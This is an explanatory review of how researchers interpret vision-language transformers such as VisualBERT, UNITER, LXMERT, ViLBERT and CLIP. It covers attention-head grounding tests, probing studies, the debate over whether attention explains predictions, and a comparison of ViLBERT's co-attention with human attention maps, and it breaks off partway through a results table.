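# Explaining how vision-language transformers combine images and text in question answering and retrieval

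## The models, the tasks and what an explanation of them has to show

A vision-language transformer is a neural network that takes an image and a text together and produces an answer, a label or a score for how well the two match. The first wave, VisualBERT, ViLBERT, LXMERT and UNITER, appeared in 2019, and OpenAI added CLIP in 2021. All five build on the transformer, a network design from machine translation, and the four from 2019 also follow BERT, a transformer that Google had trained on text the year before. Generative models that write free text have since replaced them for answering questions about pictures. But researchers used these older models to work out how to investigate which parts of the picture and which words an output depended on, and sometimes whether the picture had any influence at all.

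### Two tasks

In visual question answering, the input is a photograph and a question about it, such as "What colour is the cat?", and the output is a short answer. The models of 2019 chose that answer from a fixed list rather than composing it. *ViLBERT* (Lu, Batra and colleagues, 2019) trained its model to score each of 3,129 possible answers, and the model's answer is the one with the highest score. *VisualBERT* (Li, Yatskar and colleagues, 2019) used a list of the same length, containing the most frequent answers in the data. An explanation of such a model therefore has to account for one number, such as the score of "black".

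Image-text retrieval means finding the picture that belongs to a caption, or the caption that belongs to a picture. Given the caption "A man wears an orange hat and glasses", the model scores every photograph in a pool against it and sorts them by score. The usual measure is the share of captions for which the right photograph comes first. With a pool of 1,000 photographs, ViLBERT ranked the right one first for 58.2 per cent of captions after training on the task, and for 31.9 per cent without that training.

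### From a picture to a row of tokens

A transformer works on a sequence of vectors, one for each token, or unit of input. Text splits easily into words and pieces of words. For example, "What colour is the cat?" gives six tokens if the question mark counts as one.

Pictures have no such natural units, so the 2019 models took theirs from an object detector, a separate network that draws boxes around likely objects. In *LXMERT*, Tan and Bansal (2019) kept 36 boxes for every image. Each box enters the transformer as 2,048 numbers that describe its contents, combined with its coordinates. They kept the detector frozen while they trained the transformer. If the detector drew no box around the cat's collar, no explanation that works with boxes can single out the collar. Boxes also overlap. One may hold the whole cat, another its head, and a third the cat and the cushion it lies on, and an explanation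 can assign credit for the answer to any of them.

The transformer version of CLIP cuts the image into a grid of square patches instead of using an object detector. If the patches are 32 pixels wide, an image of 224 by 224 pixels is divided into 49 patches, and a cat may cover a dozen of them.

### Attention, heads and layers

Tokens exchange information through attention. In the form that Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, gave it, the network computes three vectors from each token: a query, a key and a value. It compares the query of one token with the keys of all the tokens that this one may draw on, turns the comparisons into weights, and uses the weights to mix the values:

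$$\mathrm{Attention}(Q,K,V)=\mathrm{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^{T}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V$$

Here $Q$, $K$ and $V$ hold the queries, keys and values as rows, and $d$ is the length of a key. The softmax function turns any list of numbers into positive weights that add up to one. Dividing by $\sqrt{d}$ keeps the products from growing so large that training stalls.

Suppose an image has three boxes, around a cat, a sofa and a lamp, and the scaled dot products of their keys with the query of the word "cat" are 3, 1 and 0. The softmax turns these into weights of about 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04. The attention output for "cat" is then 0.84 times the value vector of the cat box, plus 0.11 times that of the sofa box and 0.04 times that of the lamp box.

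An attention head is one such unit, with its own learned way of making queries, keys and values. A layer runs several heads in parallel, combines their outputs, passes each token through another small network, and adds the result to the token's previous representation. VisualBERT has 12 layers of 12 heads, so one question about one picture produces 144 tables of attention weights.

Those tables are easy to print, but there are two reasons to be cautious about treating them as explanations, even though Vaswani and colleagues remarked that attention might make models more interpretable. First, a weight measures how much of a value vector enters the mix, and even a heavily weighted vector may have no effect on the answer. Second, after the first layer, the vector at the sofa's position also contains information from other tokens, so a weight of 0.11 on that position in layer ten is not a weight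 on the sofa alone.

The network has about forty vectors but must choose an answer from just one. Most of these models follow BERT and add an extra token called CLS, for "classification", which doesn't represent any word or image region. In each layer, CLS gathers information from the other tokens by attention, and the final step uses its vector from the last layer. *UNITER* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2019), for instance, passes this vector through one more layer and a function that converts the result to a number between 0 and 1, which is the model's matching score for an image and a sentence.

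### Three designs and one question

The models differ most in where the words and the picture meet.

VisualBERT and UNITER are single-stream models, which put words and image boxes into one sequence. With 36 boxes, "What colour is the cat?" becomes a sequence of 42 tokens, not counting special tokens, and in every head each token can draw on all the others. One head's weights fill a 42 by 42 table, in which 216 entries record how much each word draws from each box and another 216 record how much each box draws from each word. Each token's weights have a fixed total across words and boxes, so any weight "cat" gives to "colour" is unavailable for the box around the cat.

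LXMERT and ViLBERT are two-stream models, which process words and boxes separately at first. In LXMERT, the question passes through nine layers of its own and the boxes through five, before both enter five joint layers. A joint layer begins with co-attention, also known as cross-attention, which compares the words' queries only with the boxes' keys, and the boxes' queries only with the words' keys. Each side then runs ordinary attention among its own tokens, so information that "cat" took from a box can reach "colour" and CLS. Lu and colleagues describe the operation in ViLBERT as an exchange of keys and values between the two streams. Each token's co-attention weights always add up to one, so "is" must spread as much weight over the boxes as "cat" does, even though no box corresponds to it.

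CLIP is a dual encoder, so it combines image and text only at the end. One network turns the image into a single vector, another turns the text into a single vector, and the score is the cosine of the angle between them. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained the two networks on 400 million image-text pairs from the internet, in batches of 32,768. In a batch of $N$ pairs, training raises the cosine of the $N$ true pairs and lowers that of the $N^2-N$ false ones. CLIP has no list of answers, so we have to rewrite the cat question as three candidate texts, "a black cat", "a white cat" and "a ginger cat", and choose the one whose vector is closest to the image's. No attention weight in CLIP connects the word "cat" with an image patch, so an explanation has to recover any such connection from the score.

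Bringing image and text together this late is a large practical advantage for retrieval. CLIP can encode a collection of photographs once and compare any new caption with the stored vectors. A single-stream model has to process every image-caption pair from scratch, which means five million pairs for a test set of 1,000 photographs with five captions each. Lu and colleagues built a single-stream baseline to compare with ViLBERT but left it out of their retrieval tests because of the computation required.

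The designs scored similarly on question answering. The same single-stream baseline reached 68.9 per cent on the standard test, against 70.6 for ViLBERT, but VisualBERT, also single-stream, reached 70.8. VisualBERT's score fell to 68.2 when Li and colleagues let it combine image and text only in one last layer. Joint processing in the early layers therefore helped, though less than one might expect given how much of the network they make up.

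The token that supplies the output also varies between models, which matters for any method that traces an output backwards. CLIP compares an image vector, which comes from a class token (*The CLIP Model is Secretly an Image-to-Prompt Converter*, 2023), with a text vector, which comes from the token that ends the sentence.

| Model | Design | Image tokens | Where the output comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
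| VisualBERT | single-stream | detected boxes | for questions, a mask token placed after the question |
| UNITER | single-stream | detected boxes | CLS |
| LXMERT | two-stream | 36 detected boxes | CLS, in the text stream |
| ViLBERT | two-stream | 10 to 36 detected boxes and one token for the whole image | product of the whole-image vector and the CLS vector |
| CLIP (transformer version) | dual encoder | square patches | cosine between the image's class token and the text's closing token |

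Before they learn to answer questions, the four models from 2019 are pre-trained on images with captions. One task is to fill gaps. Tan and Bansal give the example of a sentence missing the word "carrot", which the model can infer from the picture but not from the other words. Another task is to tell true captions from swapped ones. Neither task uses labels showing which word belongs to which image region. UNITER has an additional objective that rewards word vectors and region vectors for lying close together, but it also works without annotated pairs. Any links between words and regions that these models have after pre-training therefore formed as a by-product.

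### Three datasets

Questions about pictures have regularities, called language priors, that let a model guess the answer without the image. In VQA, the first large dataset for the task, "tennis" was the right answer to 41 per cent of the questions that began "What sport is".

In *Making the V in VQA Matter*, Goyal, Khot and colleagues (2016) tried to weaken the priors by pairing each question with a second picture. They showed crowd workers the 24 images most similar to the original and asked them to choose one for which the question still made sense but had a different answer. For a question about a cat's colour, the original might show a black cat and the second picture a white one, so a model that receives only the question must get at least one answer wrong. Balancing the answers only across the whole dataset would not have been enough, because a model could still guess from how each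 question starts.

The result, VQA v2, has about 1.1 million image-question pairs over some 200,000 photographs, with ten human answers to each question. Goyal and colleagues report that workers found no suitable second picture for 22 per cent of the original questions. A picture of a banana that is not yellow, for instance, is hard to find. In about 9 per cent of cases, the majority answer for the new picture was the same as for the original. VQA v2 still has priors, though they are weaker than its predecessor's. A later section examines how far the models rely on them.

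Hudson and Manning (2019) had more control over the questions in *GQA* because they generated them from scene graphs instead of collecting them from people. Scene graphs are annotations that list the objects in a photograph, their attributes and their relations. Hudson and Manning produced 22 million questions on 113,000 images, then sampled 1.7 million with a more even spread of answers. Each question comes with the steps that lead to its answer. For "What color is the apple on the white table?" the steps are to find the table, check that it is white, find the apple on it and return the apple's colour. The dataset therefore records which object a question is about and where it is in the picture. However, the generated questions use wording that people would seldom use.

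Flickr30k Entities is the dataset for grounding, which means linking a word or phrase to the image region it refers to. Plummer, Wang and colleagues (2015) started with 31,783 photographs, mostly of people and animals, with five captions each, and had crowd workers draw about 276,000 boxes around the things the captions mention. A phrase can have several boxes. In a wedding picture, for example, "a couple" is linked to one box for the bride and another for the groom. Words such as "outside" and "parade" have none. Researchers use the captions for retrieval and the boxes to check grounding.

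### Three questions about one answer

Suppose a model is given a photograph of a black cat on a sofa, is asked what colour the cat is, and answers "black". One can ask which regions and words raised the score of "black", whether the model connects the word "cat" with the box around the cat, and whether the photograph made any difference. The answer to one of these questions does not determine the others. If most cats in the training data were black, the model may give the same answer when the photograph is replaced with a grey rectangle. This may happen even if one of the model's heads links "cat" to the right box every time, because the later layers need not use that head's output. The photograph may also affect the answer through the wrong region. For example, a pumpkin and a broomstick in the background could raise the score of "black" even if the region containing the cat did not.

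Hudson and Manning measured how much attention two attention-based models from before the transformers placed on the image region that a question was about. One model placed 78 per cent of its attention there but answered only 50 per cent of the questions correctly, and the other placed 82 per cent there but answered only 54 per cent correctly. Attending to the right region was evidently not enough to produce the right answer. The share of attention on that region dropped to 43 per cent when the image was divided into a plain grid instead of detected objects.

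Researchers use different methods for the three questions. To find what contributed to a particular output, they compute a relevance map, which scores every image region and every word. One way to compute it is relevance propagation, which works back from the answer through the layers. To assess grounding, they check the model's internal links against boxes that people have drawn. To find out whether the image affected the prediction at all, they use input ablation, in which they remove or neutralise all or part of the image and see whether the prediction changes.

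A relevance map can be judged on its faithfulness, which is how well it reflects what the model used, and on its plausibility, which is how right it looks to a person. (GQA also reports a "plausibility" score, but that score rates answers, so "purple" is implausible as the colour of an apple.) If a model answers "black" to every question about a cat, whatever the picture shows, a map that highlights the cat is highly plausible but unfaithful. A faithful map would highlight the words of the question and nothing in the image, and most people would think it was a malfunction.

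Comparing a map with hand-drawn boxes, or with records of where people look, tests its plausibility. Testing its faithfulness requires changing the input. The usual method is the deletion test, which removes tokens in order of relevance and measures how fast accuracy falls. If the model still answers "black" with the same confidence after the highest-scoring box is removed, either the map was wrong or an overlapping box still contained the cat.

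## Attention heads that link words to image regions in VisualBERT, UNITER and LXMERT

If a model connects the word "cat" with the box around the cat, one of its attention heads may show a large weight between the two. Soon after the first models came out, one group of researchers looked for such weights by checking every head of VisualBERT against hand-drawn boxes, and another ran a wider set of tests on UNITER and LXMERT. Both found heads that link words to regions more strongly than a simple rule or a random pairing would. It is much harder to tell from attention weights whether a model's answers depend on those heads, a question that researchers working on text were already debating in 2019.

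### Each head as a pointer

The 2019 VisualBERT paper included a first version of the test, and *What Does BERT with Vision Look At?* by Li, Yatskar and colleagues (2020) added exact figures. They tested the model before training it to answer questions. It had been trained only on captioned photographs. The first were about 100,000 photographs from COCO, a collection of everyday scenes, with five captions each. The model was then trained on the Flickr30k training set so that it would be familiar with the kind of picture used in the test.

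To test one head on the word "man" in the caption "A man wears an orange hat and glasses", Li and colleagues took the head's attention weights from that word, ignored those on other words, and treated the image box with the largest remaining weight as the head's prediction. They counted the prediction as correct if its overlap with the hand-drawn box was at least half the total area the two boxes covered. They repeated this for all 144 heads and every annotated phrase in the Flickr30k Entities validation set.

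The best head was right 50.77 per cent of the time, compared with 17.33 per cent for always choosing the box the detector was most confident about. Accuracy peaked in the upper layers.

That head's score of 50.77 per cent is striking because nobody had trained it to find anything. In the 2019 paper, Li and colleagues did train VisualBERT to match phrases with boxes, using one extra attention layer, and it reached 70.4 per cent. The highest score possible with the detector's boxes was 87 per cent. A variant that combined words and boxes only in one final layer scored 70.3 per cent, so good grounding evidently didn't require twelve layers of joint processing, at least once the model was trained for it.

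They also tested words that name nothing in the picture by themselves. In the caption above, "wears" has "man" as its subject and "hat" as its object. A parser, a program that marks such grammatical relations, supplied the pairs, and Li and colleagues counted how often a head's top box for one word was the box of the word it depended on or governed. The 2019 paper singled out four relations, for which the 2020 paper gives these accuracies:

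| Relation | Example | Most confident box (%) | Best head (%) | Layer of best head |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| subject of a verb | from "wears" to the man | 23.19 | 44.64 | 5 |
| direct object | from "wears" to the hat | 9.82 | 30.24 | 11 |
| object of a preposition | from "on" to the sofa in "a cat on a sofa" | 17.34 | 32.82 | 11 |
| adjective | from "orange" to the hat | 18.67 | 45.96 | 10 |

Li and colleagues argue that these links help the model ground nouns. To distinguish the man in the white shirt from the other pedestrians, the model has to match people to their clothes, and linking "wearing" to the man would be a natural step in doing so.

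Some of the accuracy on verbs and prepositions may come from heads that link every uninformative token to the main figure in the picture. The results for punctuation, one of the ten relations listed, give some reason to suspect this. The best head for punctuation reached 48.80 per cent, against 23.32 for choosing the most confident box, although a full stop refers to nothing in a picture. In a caption such as "A man in an orange hat.", the parser attaches the full stop to "man", so a head that links such tokens to the main figure would score well.

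Li and colleagues also drew the links layer by layer for a few captions. In one, about a woman whose husband teases her, the words "husband" and "woman" both gave much of their attention weight to the box around the woman in an early layer. By the last layers, each word was linked to its own box. They interpreted this as the model refining its understanding. However, they drew each layer from a single head chosen for its accuracy, so the pictures compare six selected heads and don't show how the representation of "husband" changed from layer to layer.

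### How much weight an accurate head gives the image

Because the test ignores the weights on words, a head can pass it while taking almost nothing from the image. Li and colleagues acknowledge that a head might give all the boxes together 10 per cent of its attention and still place most of that on the right one. For the word "man", such a head might put 0.90 on the other words, 0.06 on the man's box and 0.04 on the remaining boxes. This head would pass the test, but its output for "man" would be mostly a mixture of word vectors, with a small contribution from the man's box.

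They therefore marked the heads that gave the boxes more than 20 per cent of their attention on average as actively attending to the image, and used only those heads for the grammatical relations. The 50.77 per cent is the maximum over all heads. The 20 per cent threshold is low, since a head that spread its attention evenly over 36 boxes and twelve words would give the boxes 75 per cent.

The comparison with the most confident box is also lenient, because it compares the best of 144 heads with one fixed rule and doesn't show how well the best head of an untrained network would do. The head test measures only plausibility, as does the next section's comparison of ViLBERT's co-attention with where people look.

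A model that links words to boxes well should notice when a caption belongs to another picture. Cafagna, van Deemter and Gatt (2021), in *What Vision-Language Models 'See' when they See Scenes*, tested this on pre-trained models with captions from COCO, where guessing gives 50 per cent. VisualBERT judged 64.4 per cent of the pairs correctly and LXMERT 79.3 per cent, even though both had been trained on this task with COCO captions. CLIP scored 99.1 per cent. Cafagna and colleagues suggest that LXMERT's last ten rounds of pre-training, which included question answering, made it forget some of what it knew about captions. The comparison with Li and colleagues' test of attention heads is loose, since they had given their VisualBERT extra training on Flickr30k. Still, VisualBERT's score is hard to reconcile with the idea that its output makes good use of accurate links between words and image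 regions.

### Where UNITER's attention goes

In *Behind the Scene*, Cao, Gan and colleagues (2020) examined UNITER and LXMERT with a set of probes called VALUE. Probes measure what can be read from a trained model's internal weights and vectors without changing the model. For the probes of words and regions, they used Flickr30k Entities, as in the VisualBERT test, but added the hand-drawn boxes to those from the detector, so the correct region was always among the tokens.

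For each of UNITER's 144 heads, Cao and colleagues separately summed the attention weights that CLS, the token whose final vector supplies the output, gave to words and to image regions. On average the words received more, especially in the middle layers. Training had shifted the attention of CLS a long way towards the text, since in an untrained copy of the network the regions received 0.66 of the weight and the words 0.28, roughly what evenly spread attention would give in a sequence with more regions than words.

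Cao and colleagues concluded that the model relies more on text than on the image when it makes a decision. They stated this for both designs but ran the probe only on UNITER, because in LXMERT the CLS token cannot draw on words and regions in the same step. Another of their results weakens the conclusion for UNITER as well. They sorted each layer's token vectors into two clusters, without telling the algorithm which vectors came from words, and measured how well the clusters matched the division into words and regions on a scale from 0 to 1. The match was 0.99 in the untrained network, but in the trained one it was 0.36 in the first layer and 0.20 in the last. If the vectors at word positions are no longer clearly textual, CLS may be collecting information about the image from them. Removing the image or the text altogether, as other researchers later did, is a more direct way to test which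 one a model relies on.

In another probe, Cao and colleagues counted heads that carry information from words to image regions. They called a head an image-to-text head for a given picture and caption if at least one of the roughly forty regions placed more than half of its attention on the words. Even by this generous test, only 15 per cent of UNITER's heads, about 22, qualified for more than half of the pairs. The most consistent head qualified for 92 per cent of the pairs, and some never did. UNITER's design does not impose this specialisation, whereas LXMERT's co-attention layers do.

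### Linked pairs and random pairs

Cao and colleagues then asked whether a region gives more attention to the phrase that describes it than to other phrases. They took the largest weight that the region gave to any word of the phrase, averaged it over the dataset for each head, and reported the head with the highest average. For comparison they did the same with a random noun phrase. They also measured the opposite direction, from a phrase to its region and to a random one. The results for UNITER include these:

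| Type of thing | Region to its phrase | Region to a random phrase | Phrase to its region | Phrase to a random region |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| animals | 0.285 | 0.139 | 0.137 | 0.047 |
| instruments | 0.244 | 0.091 | 0.042 | 0.031 |
| people | 0.165 | 0.106 | 0.060 | 0.035 |
| clothing | 0.157 | 0.092 | 0.040 | 0.040 |
| body parts | 0.108 | 0.084 | 0.051 | 0.038 |

The box around a dog gave the words "a brown dog" about twice the weight it gave an unrelated phrase. The random column shows that almost half of the 0.285 would have gone to any noun phrase. The difference is much smaller for people, who appear in most of the photographs. In a further check, the selected head gave the linked pair a higher weight than any other pair in 53 per cent of cases for animals, 33 per cent for people and 23 per cent for body parts.

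The links from phrases to regions were weak, and for clothing there was no difference. Cao and colleagues took this as indirect evidence that the text side takes in little information from the image. Li and colleagues had found accurate heads in VisualBERT in this same direction, from phrases to regions. The two findings are compatible because Li and colleagues ranked the boxes without considering how small the weights were.

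### Detecting a link and naming its type

Information about links might be spread over several heads, so Cao and colleagues also trained a linear classifier on all of them together. It took the attention weight between a phrase and a region from every head, multiplied each by a learned factor and added the results. In one task it predicted whether the phrase and the region belonged together. In the other it received only pairs that did, and predicted which of eight types the thing was, such as people, animals or clothing. The table gives the accuracies in per cent, along with those for an untrained network and for a classifier that used the tokens' vectors instead of attention weights.

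| Input to the classifier | Link or no link, UNITER | Link or no link, LXMERT | Type of link, UNITER | Type of link, LXMERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| guessing | 50.00 | 50.00 | 12.50 | 12.50 |
| attention weights, untrained network | 50.0 | 50.0 | 58.0 | 66.0 |
| attention weights, trained network | 52.04 | 53.68 | 75.10 | 54.47 |
| token vectors from layer 5 | 59.12 | 52.59 | 94.05 | 92.62 |

The classifier could use UNITER's attention weights to identify the type of a link three times out of four, but it could hardly tell from them whether a link existed. Cao and colleagues attribute this to differences between the heads. One head responds to animals and another to clothing, which helps the classifier tell the types apart but makes it harder to find one rule that detects links of every type.

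The classifier that identifies types is never given a mismatched phrase and region, so it doesn't need information about whether they match. It can succeed if heads treat animal words differently from clothing words, or boxes with animals differently from boxes with clothes. Results from untrained networks support this explanation. With random weights, which contain no information about what words mean, the classifier still identified 58 per cent of the types correctly for UNITER's design and 66 per cent for LXMERT's. Part of that may come from some types being more common than others, since always choosing the most common one would then beat the 12.5 per cent expected from random guessing. Training raised accuracy by 17 points over the untrained network in UNITER and lowered it by almost 12 in LXMERT. Cao and colleagues suggest that LXMERT's enforced mixing of words and regions dilutes the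 direct relation between a pair of tokens.

They caution that the text alone can leak the type to the classifier that used token vectors, which identified more than 90 per cent of the types. For example, the phrase "A guard with a white hat" already indicates that the region shows a person. The same objection applies less strongly to the attention weights, because the model computes them from the token vectors.

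The 52.04 per cent score for detecting links with UNITER can't be compared directly with the 50.77 per cent of VisualBERT's best head. VisualBERT's head had to choose among all the boxes in a picture, where the simple rule was right 17 per cent of the time. The classifier for UNITER made a yes-or-no decision, where random guessing would have scored 50 per cent. A model can do well on one test and badly on the other. Suppose a head gives the right box a weight of 0.06 and a wrong one 0.02 for one phrase, and 0.30 and 0.20 for another. It ranks the boxes correctly both times, but a classifier that looks for weights above 0.10 rejects both boxes for the first phrase and accepts both for the second. Attention weights may therefore contain usable information about which region fits a phrase best, but very little about whether any region fits.

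### The dispute over attention as explanation

Suppose a head did link words to regions reliably. Would its weights explain the model's answer? Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, argued that they would not, on the basis of experiments with text. Most of their models were BiLSTMs, an older type of network that reads a text word by word in both directions. On top of it sits a single attention layer, which gives the word vectors $h_t$ weights $\alpha_t$ that add up to one and computes the output from their mixture:

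$$\hat{y}=\sigma\Big(\theta\cdot\sum_{t}\alpha_t h_t\Big)$$

Here $\theta$ denotes the learned parameters of the last step, and $\sigma$ turns the result into a prediction. In this design, only one short step separates the attention weights from the output, so attention should be more likely to explain the prediction.

Jain and Wallace reasoned that if attention weights explain a prediction, they should agree with other measures of which words mattered. One such measure is how much the output changes when each word is left out in turn. Another is the gradient, which measures how strongly the output reacts to a small change in a word. They compared the rankings using Kendall's $\tau$, which is 1 for identical rankings and around 0 for unrelated ones. On film reviews, $\tau$ was 0.37 between attention and the gradients, and about 0.30 between attention and leaving words out. On questions about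 news articles, the values were 0.20 and 0.16. The two other measures agreed noticeably better with each other than either did with attention.

Jain and Wallace's second argument was that different attention weights should lead to a different prediction. They shuffled the weights at random and often saw little change in the output. They also searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals while leaving the output almost the same. In one scathing film review, the original weights highlighted "waste" and the altered ones highlighted "was", but the output was 0.01, clearly negative, both times. Jain and Wallace argued that if both sets of weights produce the same prediction, neither should be presented as the reason for it.

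A simpler network that processes every word in isolation gave much better agreement. On the film reviews, the correlation with the gradients rose to about 0.65. This suggests that mixing context between words lowers the agreement, and transformers mix context in every layer.

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the correlations but rejected the argument from altered weights. Jain and Wallace had chosen new weights for each text separately, independently of the network. A trained network computes its attention weights with parameters that it learned together with all the others, and no actual model had produced the altered weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter also pointed out that the search had a lot of freedom, because an average film review in the dataset has 179 tokens and there are many ways to combine 179 vectors into the same single number. They argued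 that attention provides an explanation of the prediction but need not provide the only one, so the existence of another doesn't disqualify it.

Wiegreffe and Pinter proposed their own tests, the simplest of which was to train the network with all attention weights fixed at the same value. This hardly changed the results on two news datasets. On one of them, F1, a combined measure of precision and recall, fell from 0.964 to 0.960. They excluded both datasets from further tests, remarking that "attention is not explanation if you don't need it". On medical records of diabetes, F1 fell from 0.775 to 0.706, so the weights did matter there.

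In a more elaborate test, they gave the attention weights to a small network that processed each word without its context. If the weights mark important words, they should help this network too. On the film reviews, it scored 0.905 with the original model's weights and 0.863 with equal weights. They also trained full models to make the same predictions as the original with attention weights as different as possible. This was possible, though the weights differed less from the originals than Jain and Wallace's did. With these new weights, the small network's score on the film reviews dropped to 0.700. On anaemia records, however, it scored 0.932 with the new weights and 0.931 with the originals. Whether attention weights could be replaced without loss therefore depended on the dataset.

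Later work suggests that it also depends on the task. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) applied Wiegreffe and Pinter's training procedure to question answering and to judging whether one sentence follows from another, but the procedure failed to produce models with different attention on these tasks. This is mildly encouraging for work on questions about images, although the models tested handled only text.

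### What the dispute implies for the head studies

Jain and Wallace's objections apply more to some of the findings about images and words than to others. Li and colleagues claimed that certain heads in VisualBERT link words to the correct image boxes. This claim is about the attention weights themselves, so it would remain true even if no answer depended on them. The VisualBERT model they examined had not yet learned to answer questions. The claim that UNITER relies more on text for its decisions, however, treats the CLS token's attention as evidence of what determines the output. Jain and Wallace challenged this inference, and it could fail in more ways in UNITER than in their networks because further layers process each head's output.

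Neither side of the dispute had tested anything like co-attention. Jain and Wallace explicitly excluded designs in which two inputs attend to each other, and Wiegreffe and Pinter used the same simple networks and only tasks with two classes. But one could easily apply Wiegreffe and Pinter's standard to VisualBERT by replacing the weights of its best head with equal ones and checking whether the answers get worse. The head studies did not do this. Cao and colleagues mention removing heads only as future work, to make the models smaller.

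Eggen, Lysnæs-Larsen and Strümke (2025), in *Integrating Attention into Explanation Frameworks for Language and Vision Transformers*, studied the same question in transformers, though again in ones that classify text. They ranked the words of film reviews and news articles using several methods, hid the top-ranked words from BERT and measured how far its prediction fell. Rankings from attention weights alone did notably worse than the others. When they multiplied each weight by the gradient of the output with respect to it, and kept only positive gradients, one version came close to SHAP, an established but far slower method that hides many different combinations of words. Later sections discuss the same idea of combining attention with gradients in LXMERT and VisualBERT.

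Eggen and colleagues also studied pairs of words, which is closer to asking whether "cat" and an image box belong together. For a few sample sentences, they calculated how much each pair contributed to the output beyond the two words' separate contributions. The attention weight between two words was a weak and inconsistent guide to this joint contribution, and the gradients matched it better in more layers and heads. The researchers regard attention weights as a record of how tokens exchange information, much of which reflects relations within the sentence and does not directly affect the output.

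## ViLBERT's co-attention compared with where people look

The dispute over attention had not covered co-attention. In *On the Efficacy of Co-Attention Transformer Layers in Visual Question Answering*, Sikarwar and Kreiman (2022) turned ViLBERT's co-attention weights into maps of the image and compared them with maps of the parts people had marked as necessary for answering the same questions. ViLBERT's maps agreed with people's much better than earlier models' maps did, but a map that favours the middle of every picture agreed slightly better than ViLBERT's.

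### How people marked what they needed to see

The human maps come from VQA-HAT (for "human attention"), a dataset that Das, Agrawal and colleagues collected from crowd workers for *Human Attention in Visual Question Answering* (2016). Each worker saw a blurred photograph with a question and rubbed the mouse over the places they wanted to sharpen. On the same picture, people sharpened the floor when asked "What type is the surface?" and the player and the racket when asked "Which game is being played?"

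Das and colleagues tried three versions of the task. In the first, workers didn't know the answer and often stopped too early. For example, someone counting players might find two, answer "2" and never sharpen the third. In the second, workers also saw the correct answer and had to sharpen as little as possible while still allowing another person to answer. The third version also showed them the original photograph. New participants then answered the questions from the partly sharpened pictures. They were right 75.2 per cent of the time with pictures from the first version, 78.7 per cent with the second and 71.2 per cent with the third, compared with 80.0 per cent with the full photographs. The finished dataset has maps for 58,475 training question-image pairs and 1,374 validation pairs.

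A VQA-HAT map therefore records what a person who knows the answer thinks someone else needs to see, which is not quite the same as where people look. The score of 78.7 per cent suggests that the sharpened regions are nearly always enough for a human to answer the question. But Das and colleagues point out that any larger region containing them would also be enough, so the maps don't identify the smallest region needed.

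### From co-attention weights to a map

The version of ViLBERT that Sikarwar and Kreiman used has six co-attention layers with eight heads each. To get one weight per box, they averaged over the heads and then over the words of the question:

$$A^{i}_{v}=\frac{1}{8N}\sum_{h=1}^{8}\sum_{w=1}^{N}a^{i}_{h}(w,v)$$

Here $a^{i}_{h}(w,v)$ is the weight that word $w$ gives to box $v$ in head $h$ of layer $i$, and $N$ is the number of words. Suppose that, averaged over the heads, "cat" gives 0.80 to the box around the cat and the four other words of "What colour is the cat?" give it 0.10 each. The box's average weight is then (0.80 + 0.40) / 5 = 0.24. Sikarwar and Kreiman weighted the pixels of each box by this average to produce one map for each of the six layers. The maps include only the attention from words to boxes, not from boxes to words.

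For the comparison, they shrank both maps to a grid of 14 by 14 cells, ranked the 196 cells of each by weight and computed the correlation between the two rankings. Without ties, this is

$$\rho=1-\frac{6\sum_{j}d_{j}^{2}}{n(n^{2}-1)}$$

where $d_j$ is the difference between the two ranks of cell $j$ and $n$ is 196. As with Kendall's $\tau$, identical rankings give 1. Das and colleagues had chosen a measure based on ranks so that it wouldn't matter whether a map is sharply peaked or almost flat. The disadvantage is that the order of unimportant cells counts as much as the order of important ones. On a grid of only four cells, swapping the top two lowers $\rho$ from 1 to 0.8, and so does swapping the bottom two.

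### Later layers and more boxes

With a fixed number of boxes, the correlation rose with each layer up to the fourth and then stayed about the same. It was already well above chance in the first co-attention layer, where the question has had little influence on the image side. Sikarwar and Kreiman suggest that this is because most questions in the dataset ask about objects that stand out anyway.

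Giving the model more boxes raised its accuracy on the 1,374 validation pairs from 76.57 per cent with 36 boxes to 79.39 with 72 and 80.83 with 108. The correlation with the human maps also rose in layers three to six. Sikarwar and Kreiman conclude that the object detector can be a bottleneck, since ViLBERT cannot attend to something that has no box. Some of the rise in correlation may simply be because more overlapping rectangles can more closely approximate the shape a person sharpened, even if the model's attention is no better directed.

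### Shuffled, unrelated and incomplete questions

Sikarwar and Kreiman then changed the questions without retraining the model. First they shuffled the words, so that "What color is the floor?" became "Is color floor what the?". They expected the attention maps to become less like people's, but the correlation barely changed. For the floor question it was 0.548 with the original wording and 0.556 with the words shuffled, and the model correctly answered "brown" both times. But over the whole set, accuracy fell from 76.57 to 60.2 per cent.

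Each map is an average over words, which favours this result. Word order doesn't affect an average, so shuffling can change the map only by changing the weights that individual words give to the boxes. This could have happened, because the words pass through several text layers before the first co-attention layer and can pick up context there. But "floor" apparently led to much the same boxes whatever words were next to it.

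Next they paired each image with a randomly chosen question. Accuracy dropped to 10.8 per cent, unsurprisingly, since they still compared the answers with those to the original question. When "Is this singles or doubles?" replaced the floor question, the model answered "singles" and the correlation fell to 0.02. The average correlation, though, stayed well above chance in every layer, and was considerably lower than with the right question only from the third layer on. Much of the agreement with people therefore came from the picture alone.

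Finally, they removed one type of word at a time from the questions. For example, "What is the girl holding?" without its nouns becomes "What is the holding?". Removing nouns reduced the correlation most, followed by prepositions and pronouns. Removing other types of word had little effect.

Sikarwar and Kreiman infer that specific keywords direct the model's visual attention and that the meaning of the question as a whole plays little part. The results support this for the averaged maps, though individual heads might still respond to word order. But shuffling the words lowered accuracy by 16 points and barely changed the maps, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that such a map explains an answer. This is perhaps unsurprising, since "What colour is the floor?" and "What is the floor made of?" both direct attention to the floor but need different answers. A map of where the model attended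 doesn't show what information it took from there or how it used it.

### How close the maps came to people's

The next table combines the figures from Sikarwar and Kreiman with baselines that Das and colleagues published for the same validation set. SAN-2 and HieCoAtt are pre-transformer question-answering models that combine a convolutional network for the image with an LSTM for the text. The saliency map comes from a model trained to predict where people look when they view a picture with no question to answer. The last column covers only pairs whose human map is not concentrated in the centre of the picture.

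| Map compared with a human map | Correlation, all pairs | Correlation, non-central pairs |
|---|---|---|
| random | 0.000 | |
| SAN-2 | 0.249 | 0.038 |
| HieCoAtt, question level | 0.264 | 0.114 |
| ViLBERT | 0.434 | |
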